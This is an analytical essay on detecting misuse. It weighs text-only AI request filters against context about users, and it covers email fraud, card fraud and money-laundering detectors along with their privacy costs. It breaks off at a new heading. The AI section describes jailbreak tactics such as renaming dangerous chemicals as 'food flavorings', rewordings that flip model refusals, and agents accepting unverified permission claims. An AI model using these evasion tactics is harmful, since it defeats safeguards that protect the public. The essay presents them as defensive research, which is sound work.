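# User context in AI misuse detection: what it adds to the text of a request, and what it costs in privacy

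## What the text of a request can and cannot show about intent

Misuse detection means finding the few people who use a service to do harm. Email providers look for fraud, banks for money laundering, social platforms for harassment, and AI companies for requests that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. A detector can use the text of a single message, and it can also use what the provider knows about the sender, such as the age of the account, the people they deal with and what they did earlier that day. This information can settle questions that the text leaves open, but gathering it means watching many people who have done nothing wrong.

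A dual-use request is one that can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose in the same words. For example, a network administrator might ask an AI model how to list the accounts on a server because they want to check who still has access after staff have left. An intruder who has just got in might ask the same question to find an account worth taking over. Windows, macOS and Linux all have commands for the job. *Account Discovery* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, lists dozens of hacking groups and malicious programs that have collected account names. One of the groups, Volt Typhoon, works for the Chinese state and used the ordinary Windows commands.

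Someone might ask for help writing a short, warm message to a former partner, saying they hope the new job is going well. The message is kind if the two are on good terms, but it is harassment if the former partner has asked for no contact, however gentle the wording. Nothing in the text is suspicious, because the harm comes from a fact about the two people that the text does not mention.

### What text filters do well

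A text-only classifier is a filter that scores a request, or a request together with the model's reply, using only the words and no information about the sender. The operator picks the score above which the system blocks or reviews the text. Developers build a classifier by showing a language model many examples labelled harmful or harmless and adjusting it until its scores match the labels. The examples need not come from real users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters for the company's Claude models that are trained on synthetic conversations, which Anthropic generates from written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Training sets have grown quickly. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard,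 Meta's 2023 filter, and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, a 2025 filter.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

Current filters are good at judging requests whose wording reveals their purpose. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best filter for incoming requests, a Qwen3Guard model, caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. A year earlier, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that asking a general model such as GPT-4 whether a prompt was harmful worked better than every specialised filter tested. Specialised filters have since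 caught up with general models on plain requests, and they run about five times faster.

Two features of the *BELLS-O* test make the filters look better than they are, though. The test deliberately leaves out borderline requests, so it has no dual-use cases. It also has only 300 harmless prompts, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts overall would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that on other test collections the four best filters, including Qwen3Guard, scored between 83 and 85 out of 100 on F1, which averages precision and recall.

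Filters also wrongly flag harmless requests that are worded unusually. For example, people sometimes put a harmless question inside a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. In the *BELLS-O* comparison, the median specialised filter flagged half of these prompts, while general models used as filters flagged about 14%.

A filter works better when it is given more of the conversation, even if that is still only text. Attackers had learned to have Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked like a recipe when read alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate filters for requests and replies with a single filter that checks both together. Hired testers then found 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from 0.019. A later version flagged only 0.05%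 of real traffic, but it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about.

### When the words are the same

Outside such subjects, the question alone often doesn't show the user's purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, pairs everyday queries with opposite motives. For example, the person asking how to make fire without matches is either a camper or someone planning a crime who wants to be able to burn the evidence.

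Models trained to refuse according to intent end up responding to phrasing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. The model fully answered the drier, more technical version and refused the other. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found the same thing with a request to search cloud storage for passwords and then delete the logs. Three leading models refused or complied depending only on the preamble. The researchers write that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone.

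Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with the same task but a different stated purpose, ranging from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Models with similar average safety differed a good deal in how often they stayed safe across a whole set, and rewording an ambiguous prompt could change a model's answer from safe to unsafe.

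One option is to stop guessing at intent. OpenAI now trains its models to judge whether an answer would materially help someone do harm, and to give a limited answer where it might. Linder and colleagues propose scoring the technical substance of a request, including how much of an attack it would carry out and how often legitimate defenders need it. Both approaches make sense when the information itself is dangerous. They help little with the account listing, which is harmless information found in any manual, and not at all with the message to the former partner. Linder and colleagues list the lack of user history as a limitation of their scheme.

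### Four kinds of relational context

Relational context is information about the sender's history, their ties to other people and accounts, and the task a request is part of. It comes in four kinds, which differ in who holds the information and who loses privacy when a provider collects it.

The text of a single request doesn't show the sender's history. An account that has asked about server maintenance every week for two years looks different from one opened this morning. History also shows how requests change, such as when a sender is refused several times and then sends a blander version of the same request.

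**The sender's tie to the person affected** decides the case of the former partner. It includes whether the two people know each other, whether they normally write to each other, and whether one has blocked the other.

Shared payment cards, devices or phrasing can show that one operator runs several accounts, which matters when someone spreads a harmful task across many of them.

The workflow around a request can help show intent: what came just before it, what comes next and what system it touches. AWS's *Account Discovery*, guidance for people who defend cloud systems, advises treating the listing of accounts "as part of a chain of behavior". After listing accounts, an administrator might close three of them, while an intruder might try to log in to another machine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide a request's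 path through an AI application into eight stages, from the user's first prompt through searches and tool calls to the final reply, and argue for keeping records along the whole path.

Workflow context is useful only if the system checks it. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents tend to judge whether a target is legitimate to hack by its written address. An address that looks like a local test machine may lead to a live system, and one that looks live may lead to a test machine. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on flaws planted in copies of real websites. Agents investigated the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. They also could not confirm that the user had permission, since an intruder can type "I am the administrator" too.

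### The ceiling on any filter

There is an exact limit on what a filter can do with the text alone. Let $P_1(x)$ be the probability that a harmful sender writes the text $x$, and $P_0(x)$ the probability that a harmless sender does. The total variation distance between the two is

$$TV(P_1,P_0)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_1(x)-P_0(x)|.$$

It runs from 0, when both groups write exactly the same things equally often, to 1, when they never write the same thing. For every filter that sees only $x$,

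$$\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate}\;\le\;TV(P_1,P_0).$$

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) derives the bound for monitors of AI agents and notes that it applies to everything the monitor receives. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), on detecting where images come from, proves that a filter can reach the bound. Applied to misuse, this filter would flag each text that harmful senders are at least as likely to write as harmless senders are.

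To use invented numbers for the account-listing example, suppose 99% of administrators and 90% of intruders ask the plain question, and the rest add that the command should leave no trace in the logs. The distance is then 0.09. The best filter flags the added phrase, which catches 10% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of administrators, and more training data or computing power cannot increase that difference. Once intruders learn to drop the phrase, the distance falls to 0.01, and a filter that catches 90% of them must also flag at least 89% of administrators. This is consistent with the 94.9% in *BELLS-O*, because the distance is large for prompts chosen to be plainly harmful or plainly harmless but can be close to zero for dual-use requests.

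Adding context changes the filter's input from the text $x$ to the pair $(x,c)$. The ceiling cannot fall, because the filter can ignore $c$. It rises if $c$ separates the two groups in a way the text did not. For example, if 70% of administrators' requests and 5% of intruders' requests match an open maintenance ticket, regardless of wording, the ceiling rises from 0.09 to 0.65.

A user's history raises the limit on how accurate detection can be, because evidence accumulates across requests. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows this for telling machine writing from human writing. If single texts from two sources lie at distance $\delta$, then $n$ independent texts from one source lie at a distance of at least $1-2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$ from $n$ texts from the other. With $\delta=0.1$, a single text is nearly useless, while 600 texts guarantee a distance of 0.90. This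 result assumes that all the texts come from the same source in the same way. It therefore doesn't cover someone who misuses an AI model once in a year of 600 requests, because the other 599 look like everyone else's.

A real system can still do worse with context than without it. The ceiling describes the best possible filter, but developers have to train theirs on examples. They can generate millions of synthetic requests, but a record of how an intruder's account behaved over six months has to come from a real intruder. With few such records, a model may learn coincidental patterns, such as the country or time zone the known cases shared, and then flag harmless people who share them too. Attackers also adapt, and can let an account age before using it.

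The limit is tighter still if a detector must be fair to every individual. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a university that wants a false positive rate below 1% for each student, not just on average. If the student whose writing most resembles the machine's is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays. Professional security testers are in a similar position to that student in misuse detection, because their job involves asking the same things intruders ask.

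### What rarity does to precision

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A text filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 900 of the harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to read, on average, more than a hundred flagged requests to find a harmful one.

If a context signal appears in 80% of harmful cases and 2% of harmless ones, independently of the text score, then flagging only requests with both the text flag and the context signal leaves 720 harmful requests and about 2,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 26%, but recall falls to 72% because 180 harmful requests that the text filter caught go through. The text flag multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 by 90, and the context signal multiplies them by another 40.

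Switching to the new rule lowered recall minus false positive rate from 0.89 to 0.72, though most operators would much prefer the new rule. The ceiling on that difference, the total variation, rose from 0.89 to 0.95 for these two signals. The rule that reaches 0.95 flags a request if either sign is present, so it catches 980 harmful requests but also flags nearly 300,000 harmless ones. Total variation treats a percentage point of missed harm and a percentage point of false alarms as equally bad, but harm is so rare here that a point of false alarms is 100,000 requests, far more than a point of missed harm. The ceiling is therefore a good guide to whether a signal carries information, but a poor one for setting the threshold.

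Better text filtering can provide some of the same benefit without examining anyone's history. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, roughly what Anthropic reports for its weapons filter, the filter would flag about 5,000 harmless requests along with the 900 harmful ones, a precision of 15%. Where the wording does distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, improving the text filter is a less expensive and less intrusive first step.

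The 26% figure also assumes that the text and context signals are independent, which is often false. Suppose the context signal is that an account has asked many security questions before. Few users overall have such a history, but many of the harmless users whose requests trigger a hacking filter do, because they are largely security professionals. The table keeps the 720 harmful requests fixed and varies how often the context signal appears among the 100,000 harmless requests that the text filter flagged.

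| Signal present among harmless requests already flagged | Harmless requests still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 200 | 78% |
| 2% (independent) | 2,000 | 26% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.7% |

Every row is compatible with a signal that only 2% of harmless requests carry overall. In the last row, adding the signal gives the system lower precision and lower recall than the text filter alone. The top row shows a well-chosen signal. The absence of a maintenance ticket might come close to it if the professionals who trip the filter nearly always have a ticket. Anyone assessing a context signal should therefore measure how often it appears among the harmless requests that the text filter flags, because its rate among all users is a poor guide to what it will add.

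### When a prompt becomes evidence about its author

Precision does not measure what people lose by being observed. A common way to think about that loss is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy is breached when information flows against the norms of the setting it came from. On this view, information can be private without being secret. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist. If the same information reaches the patient's employer, the patient's privacy has been breached, even if the employer keeps it confidential. Nissenbaum describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

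A person writing to a former partner may tell an AI model about the break-up so that the draft strikes the right tone. They share this information on the understanding that it will help produce a reply. A filter that scans the prompt, decides whether the model should answer and keeps nothing stays close to that understanding. If the provider instead stores the prompt and uses it in an account risk rating, a running estimate of how likely the account is to misuse the service, the terms on which the user shared the information have changed, even though the words, the sender and the company receiving them are the same. What the user offered as background to a request has become evidence about the user, and it may affect how the system treats an unrelated question months later.

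The rating can still be right. Nissenbaum's approach allows a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it better than the old one did, and a provider could argue that keeping stalkers off its service does so. This argument is easier to make for some kinds of context than for others. An administrator expects an employer's maintenance tickets to be checked against activity on the employer's servers. The former partner may never have used the service and has agreed to nothing, but the one fact that would settle the case is the former partner's request for no contact. The provider can learn of that request only by collecting the information from the former partner or inferring it from what the sender types.

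## Fraudulent email that reads like ordinary business

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager, colleague or supplier and asks an employee to make a payment, change the bank details on an invoice or send confidential records. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $3 billion in losses from this fraud in 2025, more than from any other type of crime except investment fraud.

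A fraudulent email is often only a line or two long, such as a note that appears to come from the chief executive and asks whether the recipient is free to send a wire transfer. Real chief executives write such notes too. In *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019) found that about 60% of 3,000 attacks contained no link. About 47% asked for a wire transfer outright, while another 12% only tried to start a conversation and usually asked for money after the target replied. Ordinary spam filters look for malware, links to known bad sites or the same text sent to hundreds of people, and most of these messages have none of those. Protecting only the finance department would not help much, because more than half of the recipients worked outside finance, personnel and senior management.

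The usual sign of fraud is a mismatch between the sender's name and address. For example, an email might have the chief executive's name on it but come from an address she has never used. Her employer can check this because it has her past emails.

### How BEC-Guard uses past mail

Cidon and colleagues built BEC-Guard, a detector that the security company Barracuda Networks has run for its customers since July 2017. It connects to an organisation's cloud email system and goes through up to a year of old mail, though a month is enough for it to work well. It counts how often each sender name has appeared with each address and how often each reply address has appeared.

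BEC-Guard's impersonation classifier uses only an email's metadata, such as the sender, the recipients and the reply address. It matches the sender's name against the list of employees, allowing for nicknames, middle names and reversed order. It then checks whether the address belongs to the company, how often that name has appeared with it, and whether replies would go to a different address. The last check catches fraudsters who forge an employee's real address but need the replies to reach them. A match on a common name counts for less, because an outside sender called John Smith may not be the employee or anyone pretending to be him. Services such as LinkedIn also send mail in employees' names with a different reply address, so BEC-Guard keeps a list of such services.

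Two more classifiers then examine only the emails that look like impersonation. One scores words and pairs of words by how often they occur in the email and how rare they are in other mail, then compares the result with labelled examples. The top-scoring phrases in fraudulent emails include "got moment", "urgent" and "complete task". The other classifier checks links and treats rarely visited or newly registered sites as suspicious. If either flags an email, BEC-Guard moves it to a quarantine folder.

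Fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack, so finding a thousand examples by reading mail at random would have meant reading about 50 million emails. The researchers instead labelled emails in two steps. They first queried the database for emails that carried an employee's name but had an unfamiliar sender or reply address. They labelled the matches as impersonation and everything else as legitimate, and trained the impersonation classifier on those labels. They then ran that classifier on fresh mail and sorted the 300,000 emails it flagged into fraudulent and harmless. Most needed little attention because they came from helpdesk systems and similar services. Customers also report missed attacks and false alarms, which staff check before using them as further examples.

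The main test used 200 million emails from several hundred organisations in June 2018, in which the researchers had found 4,221 attacks. They trained on half of the data and tested on the rest. The impersonation classifier alone caught every known attack, but its precision was only 11.7%, with one false alarm in every 6,300 emails. Adding the text and link classifiers lowered recall to 96.9%, raised precision to 98.2% and cut false alarms to one in 5.3 million emails. In a company where 10,000 people each receive 100 emails a day, this would reduce false alarms from about 160 a day to about one every five days.

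This comparison shows only how much an email's content adds to its metadata, because Cidon and colleagues did not test the content classifiers alone. The gain from adding metadata to content is probably large, since plenty of honest office mail is urgent. The researchers also note that flagging emails for linking to a small or new website would cause many false alarms unless a sign of impersonation were also required.

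The recall figures overstate how well BEC-Guard detects attacks, because the researchers found the known attacks by searching for the same mismatches that the impersonation classifier uses. The count would therefore leave out any attack with no mismatch. As a check, they looked at one month in five organisations that had reported missed attacks, and found that BEC-Guard had caught 60 attacks and missed five. In two of the missed attacks, the fraudster had posed as an outside contact, such as a supplier. BEC-Guard tracked only employees' names, so it could miss one of the most common forms of this fraud, in which someone posing as a supplier sends new bank details.

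### Detection without the message text

In an earlier study, *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) looked for credential spearphishing, in which a tailored email leads an employee to a fake login page that steals their password. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California gave them records of 370 million emails from nearly four years, with names and addresses scrambled and the message text left out.

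An unfamiliar sender is not enough to justify an alert. In the emails studied, more than 40% of sender names appeared in only one email. Among names that appeared on over 100 emails, 52% were linked to more than one address. Flagging every new name that never became a regular correspondent would have produced over 1.1 million alerts.

Their detector therefore looked for an unusual sender combined with an unusual link, and considered only emails in which someone had clicked a link. A link was unusual if it led to a site that few colleagues had visited or that they had only recently begun to visit. For mail from a colleague's own account, the detector checked whether the sender had logged in from a city that was new for them and rare among other staff. Each click's score was the number of other clicks that it matched or exceeded in suspiciousness on every measure. The security team received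 the highest-scoring clicks, with a target of ten a day.

The detector caught 17 of 19 known attacks, including two successful password thefts that the laboratory had not noticed. Standard methods for finding unusual events caught at most four with the same number of alerts. They wasted alerts on clicks that were unusual but harmless, such as those involving a remote employee who always logged in from a distant city.

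The false positive rate was 0.004%, but attacks were so rare that only about one alert in 500 was real, according to Cidon and colleagues. The laboratory could tolerate this because an analyst needed less than 15 minutes to review a month of alerts. The analyst could dismiss 98% of them in about two seconds each by looking at the subject line, sender and link. A system that quarantines mail automatically, as BEC-Guard does, needs far higher precision.

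### When the account is genuine

BEC-Guard mainly checks whether a name and an address belong together. That check passes when a fraudster steals a colleague's password and writes from the colleague's own account. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, studied this kind of attack in 113 million emails that employees at 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They found 154 hijacked accounts. Among organisations chosen at random, 14% had at least one such attack in the seven months.

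The attackers blended in with normal use of the accounts. All but three of the 180 incidents happened on weekdays, and of the 165 that came from accounts in regular use, 147 fell within the hours when the owner normally sent mail. When recipients wrote back to ask whether a message was real, 27 of the attackers reassured them, and 30 deleted messages within seconds to keep the owner from noticing. A colleague's long record of honest mail helps the attacker, because people trust the account and filters treat it as legitimate.

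The number of recipients did stand out, exceeding 100 in 94% of cases. The researchers built a detector that used the number of recipients, whether those people usually received mail together, how well known the linked site was, and whether the text contained any of about 150 phrases common in phishing. They tested it on later mail, including mail from 40 organisations that were not in its training data. It caught 87.3% of known incidents and raised 316 false alarms in 87 million emails, so 23.3% of its alerts were correct.

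The text contributed little to this result, since phrases carried only 6% of the weight in the model. The researchers also tried two detectors that relied more on wording, for example by comparing new emails with known phishing messages. The main detector found more than ten times as many attacks as these did, and missed only two that they caught. This is strong evidence that behaviour is more useful than wording for detecting attacks, at least in mass mailings.

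The study by Ho and colleagues provides much less evidence about careful attackers, because its known incidents came from users' reports and the detectors themselves, which are both more likely to pick up a message sent to hundreds of people. An attacker who reads through a stolen mailbox and then sends one person in accounts a message with no link, about an invoice that person is expecting, would probably get through. Ho and colleagues suggest also using login records and signs that someone is searching the mailbox for targets. Both would require recording more of what the account's real owner does.

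### Since attackers began using AI

All three studies used mail from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Clumsy English has since become a poorer clue. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which describes a study with university researchers, estimates that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025 but only about 14% of business email compromise. The researchers checked their AI-text detector against emails from before ChatGPT's release. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly use AI to remove errors and have not changed their strategies. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI tied just over $30 million of the 2025 losses from business email compromise to AI, about 1% of the total, and said that its AI figures may be too low.

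Personal detail in a phishing email seems to matter more than polished writing. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university. For one group, AI models used the results of a web search for each person's address to write a tailored message, at a cost of about three cents each. On average, 10.0% of these recipients clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic emails, and it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. The click rate for emails that people had tailored by hand was 24.2%.

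If fraudulent emails become easy to tailor, some of the older behavioural clues could also become less reliable. In 2018 only 7% of the hijacked-account incidents used details specific to the target, and the attackers compensated by sending many messages. An attacker who can write a convincing message to each person may need fewer recipients, and the number of recipients was one of the detector's two strongest signals. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) points out that rewording also defeats filters that match new mail against known fraudulent messages.

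The text of a fraudulent email still provides some evidence of fraud, because it has to include a request. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector that was trained only on older phishing and harmless mail, yet had an F1 score of 91% against AI-written spearphishing. Another caught 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails. The hard part is avoiding false alarms across millions of ordinary emails, and neither figure shows how many the detectors would raise.

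Researchers still build detectors around behaviour. *PhishSigma++* (2026) looks for inconsistencies between the sender, the role they claim and the site they link to. *Filter-then-Verify* (2026) looks for senders whose daily mail volume suddenly jumps, then checks whether they normally write to those recipients. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2018 tests on recent mail, so it is unclear how well behavioural detection still works. BEC-Guard's impersonation check should still work fairly well, since rewording a message does not change the address it came from. Its text classifier is more vulnerable. In the 2018 test it missed a request for gift cards because no attack in its training data had asked for them. A company that could no longer rely on the text classifier would again get roughly 160 false alarms a day.

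### What the employer reads, and who agreed to it

To get this protection, an employer lets BEC-Guard go through its whole mail archive, including mail between colleagues. The software can also detect whether someone has opened a message. One administrator can grant access for all accounts. Cidon and colleagues say that customers gave legal consent and could withdraw it, that only the five researchers who developed the system could see the emails, and that they deleted those they no longer needed for training.

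People probably accept this more readily than they would if an outside service read the same mail. The employer already holds the mail, provides the accounts for its own business and loses the money when a payment goes to a fraudster. Under contextual integrity, checking which addresses a manager uses fits the setting the mail came from. The system also usually just quarantines the message and records nothing against an employee. A consumer email provider that built the same records would see a person's dealings with their doctor, family and employer together. The distinction between employer and outside service is not clear-cut, however, because Barracuda is itself an outside company and trains its classifiers on mail from many customers together, though it keeps separate address counts for each organisation.

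Employees can object that their employer consented but they did not. The outsiders who write to them did not consent either. Work mail includes messages about illness, pay disputes and union business, and a record of who writes to whom could help a manager find out who is organising colleagues or looking for another job. Employees have more reason to trust a promise to use the records only against fraud if they can check that it is kept.

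This objection is stronger for detectors of hijacked accounts, because they monitor what employees send. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) describes systems that profile each sender's words, formatting, sending times and recipients to judge whether an email is really theirs. False alarms can also hurt people. For example, BEC-Guard sometimes quarantined requests from former employees who wrote from a personal address to ask for their tax forms.

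A detector can intrude on employees' privacy without reading their messages. The Berkeley detector used no message text, but it needed records of the websites employees visited and the cities they logged in from. Some employees would mind that more than an automated scan of their invoices.

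## Payment fraud and money laundering

A card payment consists of little more than an amount, a time, a merchant and a card number, so it gives a detector even less to read than a one-line email. Someone with a stolen number often buys the same things from the same online shops as everyone else. In *APATE*, Van Vlasselaer, Bravo and colleagues (2015) studied 3.3 million online payments on cards from a large Belgian issuer. The average payment was about €79, and none of the few payments above €5,000 was fraudulent, so a search for very large sums would have found no fraud.

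Location was more useful. About 8.5% of payments took place outside the European Union, and 5.4% of those were fraudulent, compared with 0.05% of payments within Belgium. An issuer that refused every payment outside the EU would have stopped nearly 60% of the fraud. It would also have refused about 8% of all honest payments, and about 95% of its refusals would have been mistakes.

### Turning a customer's history into numbers

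Issuers detect fraud better when they compare a payment with the same customer's earlier payments. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues used three measures from marketing: recency (the time since the last payment), frequency (the number of payments in a period) and monetary value (the average amount).

Suppose two people each try to pay €80 by card to an online electronics shop at three in the afternoon. The first card was used for five payments in the past week, of €60, €75, €90, €70 and €105, the latest two days ago. The second was used for a €12 payment six days ago and then not again until the past hour, when it was used for payments of €75, €80, €95 and €98.

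| | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last payment | 2 days | 6 minutes |
| Payments in the past hour | 0 | 4 |
| Payments in the past week | 5 | 5 |
| Average amount in the past week | €80 | €72 |

The two cards look much the same over a week but very different over an hour. The second pattern fits a thief emptying a card before the owner notices, but it also fits someone buying Christmas presents in one sitting.

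APATE, the detector the researchers built, calculates these measures over the past hour, day and week, both for all of a card's payments and separately for those with the same merchant, type of merchant, country or currency. This produces 45 numbers. Another 15 yes-or-no features record whether the payment is the first of its kind in the period.

A detector that looks for departures from past spending will also flag people whose lives have changed, such as someone who has just moved abroad. It often has no recent history to compare a payment with, since 52% of the payments were the card's first online payment in a week.

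### How suspicion spreads from known fraud

A merchant usually has a history even when the card does not. APATE therefore also builds a network of cards, merchants and payments, in which each payment connects one card to one merchant. It feeds suspicion in at the payments already known to be fraudulent and passes it along the connections in repeated rounds:

$$\xi_k = 0.85\,Q\,\xi_{k-1} + 0.15\,z$$

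Here $\xi_k$ lists the suspicion score of every card, merchant and payment after $k$ rounds, $Q$ describes how each divides its score among its neighbours, and $z$ marks the known frauds. In each round, 85% of the suspicion moves along the connections and 15% is added at the known frauds, which keeps scores highest near them. The rounds continue until the scores settle.

If a fraudulent payment has a score of 1, it passes 0.425 to the card and 0.425 to the shop. A shop with 100 equally recent payments passes about 0.0036 to each. A shop with ten would pass about 0.036 to each, so one fraud casts far more suspicion on the customers of a small shop than on those of a large one.

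APATE also gives less weight to older connections and known frauds, multiplying the weight of each by $e^{-\gamma h}$, where $h$ is the time elapsed. It has three versions, in which the weight falls close to zero after a day, a week or a month. In the monthly version $\gamma$ is 0.0001, so if $h$ is in minutes, a fraud loses half its weight in just under five days. APATE recalculates the suspicion scores every midnight. During the day it combines the existing scores of the card and the merchant, because the issuer has only six seconds to accept or refuse a payment.

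Van Vlasselaer and colleagues trained the detector on earlier weeks and tested it on about 500,000 payments from the last week. They measured the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random fraudulent payment a higher score than a random honest one. The AUC was 0.953 with the customer's history alone, 0.920 with the network scores alone and 0.986 with both plus a few minor features. The full detector therefore put 1.4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.7% for history alone. It caught 87.4% of fraud while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments.

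Even so, many of the alerts would have been wrong. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how common fraud was, from about 0.8% to 1.5% of payments, which would mean that between 40% and 56% of alerts were correct. Many other studies of card fraud report rates below 0.5%, and at those rates at most about 30% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Some of the fraud labels also came from the payment processor's existing detectors, so part of the result may reflect how closely APATE matches their output.

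The two most useful features in APATE both concerned the merchant. But in a thesis on card fraud, Jurgovsky found that summaries of a customer's payments were more useful than summaries of a merchant's. The difference matters to customers because a score based on the merchant can make them look suspicious for shopping where a stranger used a stolen card.

### Simple averages and elaborate networks

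Simple methods for learning from connections between accounts can work better than elaborate ones. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on ten real datasets. The models included graph neural networks, which learn how to combine information from each account's neighbours. A much simpler method averaged the features of each account's neighbours and gave these averages, along with the account's own features, to XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It generally beat the graph neural networks.

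The benefit of using neighbours varied widely between datasets. The researchers measured average precision, which is precision averaged over different levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. In T-Finance, a network of transactions between accounts, adding neighbours raised XGBoost's score from 82.6 to 90.1. In Elliptic, which covers Bitcoin payments, the score rose only from 76.9 to 77.8, and in DGraph-Fin, where the task is to find overdue loans, it rose from 2.8 to 3.8. T-Finance has about 540 connections per account and the other two have little more than one, which probably explains much of the difference.

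A harder test on Elliptic hid the test cases and their connections during training, which is closer to a bank's situation when new customers arrive. XGBoost with neighbour averages dropped from a score of 90 to 76, while a graph neural network designed to find anomalies dropped from 87 to 22. A bank that already has a good record of each customer's behaviour may therefore gain little from an elaborate model of the connections between customers.

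### From one bank to many

Money launderers disguise where criminal money came from, often by moving it through several banks. A launderer might split a sum among many people's accounts, move it through further layers of accounts and then gather it again. Each bank may see only one ordinary transfer in and one out.

In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, tested how much combining payment data across banks and countries would help detect money laundering. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 institutions in six countries, and planted laundering schemes in the data. Fixed rules applied to one bank's data at a time found up to 25% of the launderers. A graph neural network with all six countries' payments found about 80%.

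That comparison changes both the software and the data. Even when each bank used only its own data, machine learning found more than twice the share that the rules found, so roughly half of the rise came from better software.

The researchers then tried to pool the data without exposing it. They first wanted to use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but the encrypted payments needed too much memory. Instead, they encrypted the account identifiers and added random noise to the other payment data. With these protections, pooling all six countries' data still detected about 75% of launderers, compared with about 60% for separate national pools. In another version, the banks kept their data and shared only updates to a common model. This method detected slightly under 70% of launderers, but it reduced false alarms by only 40% relative to the single-bank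 rules, compared with 80% for the international pool. None of these methods makes people fully anonymous, since someone with the key or outside information may still be able to identify them.

Project Hertha, a 2025 study by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, used a fairer baseline. The hub's report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, describes a simulation of 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 308 million payments over a year. Both the banks and the operator of the payment system used XGBoost. The banks had full information about their own customers, while the operator had only the time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers of payments between all the banks. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

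| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known laundering patterns | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The hub calls the improvement "material, but small". It was largest for schemes that spread across many accounts at different banks. About 1% of the simulated accounts were illicit, so flagging 1% of accounts and finding half of the illicit ones means about half of the flagged accounts were innocent. A more advanced model raised the operator's average precision from 40 to 46.

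Hertha's arrangement is also less intrusive than a new central database, because the operator already handles the payments. The operator would send the affected banks risk scores and some additional metadata. It would still use payment records to judge the people who made the payments.

Simulated data cannot show how well either system would work on real criminals, because the researchers decided what laundering looked like and then measured how much of it they found. Aurora assumed that launderers' habits stay the same and that every bank keeps complete records in one format, while Hertha left out business accounts. The simulations also cannot show which honest people the systems would flag most often, who might include migrants who send money home or traders who handle a lot of cash. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page, updated in July 2025, announces a new phase that aims to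 run real-world tests.

### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

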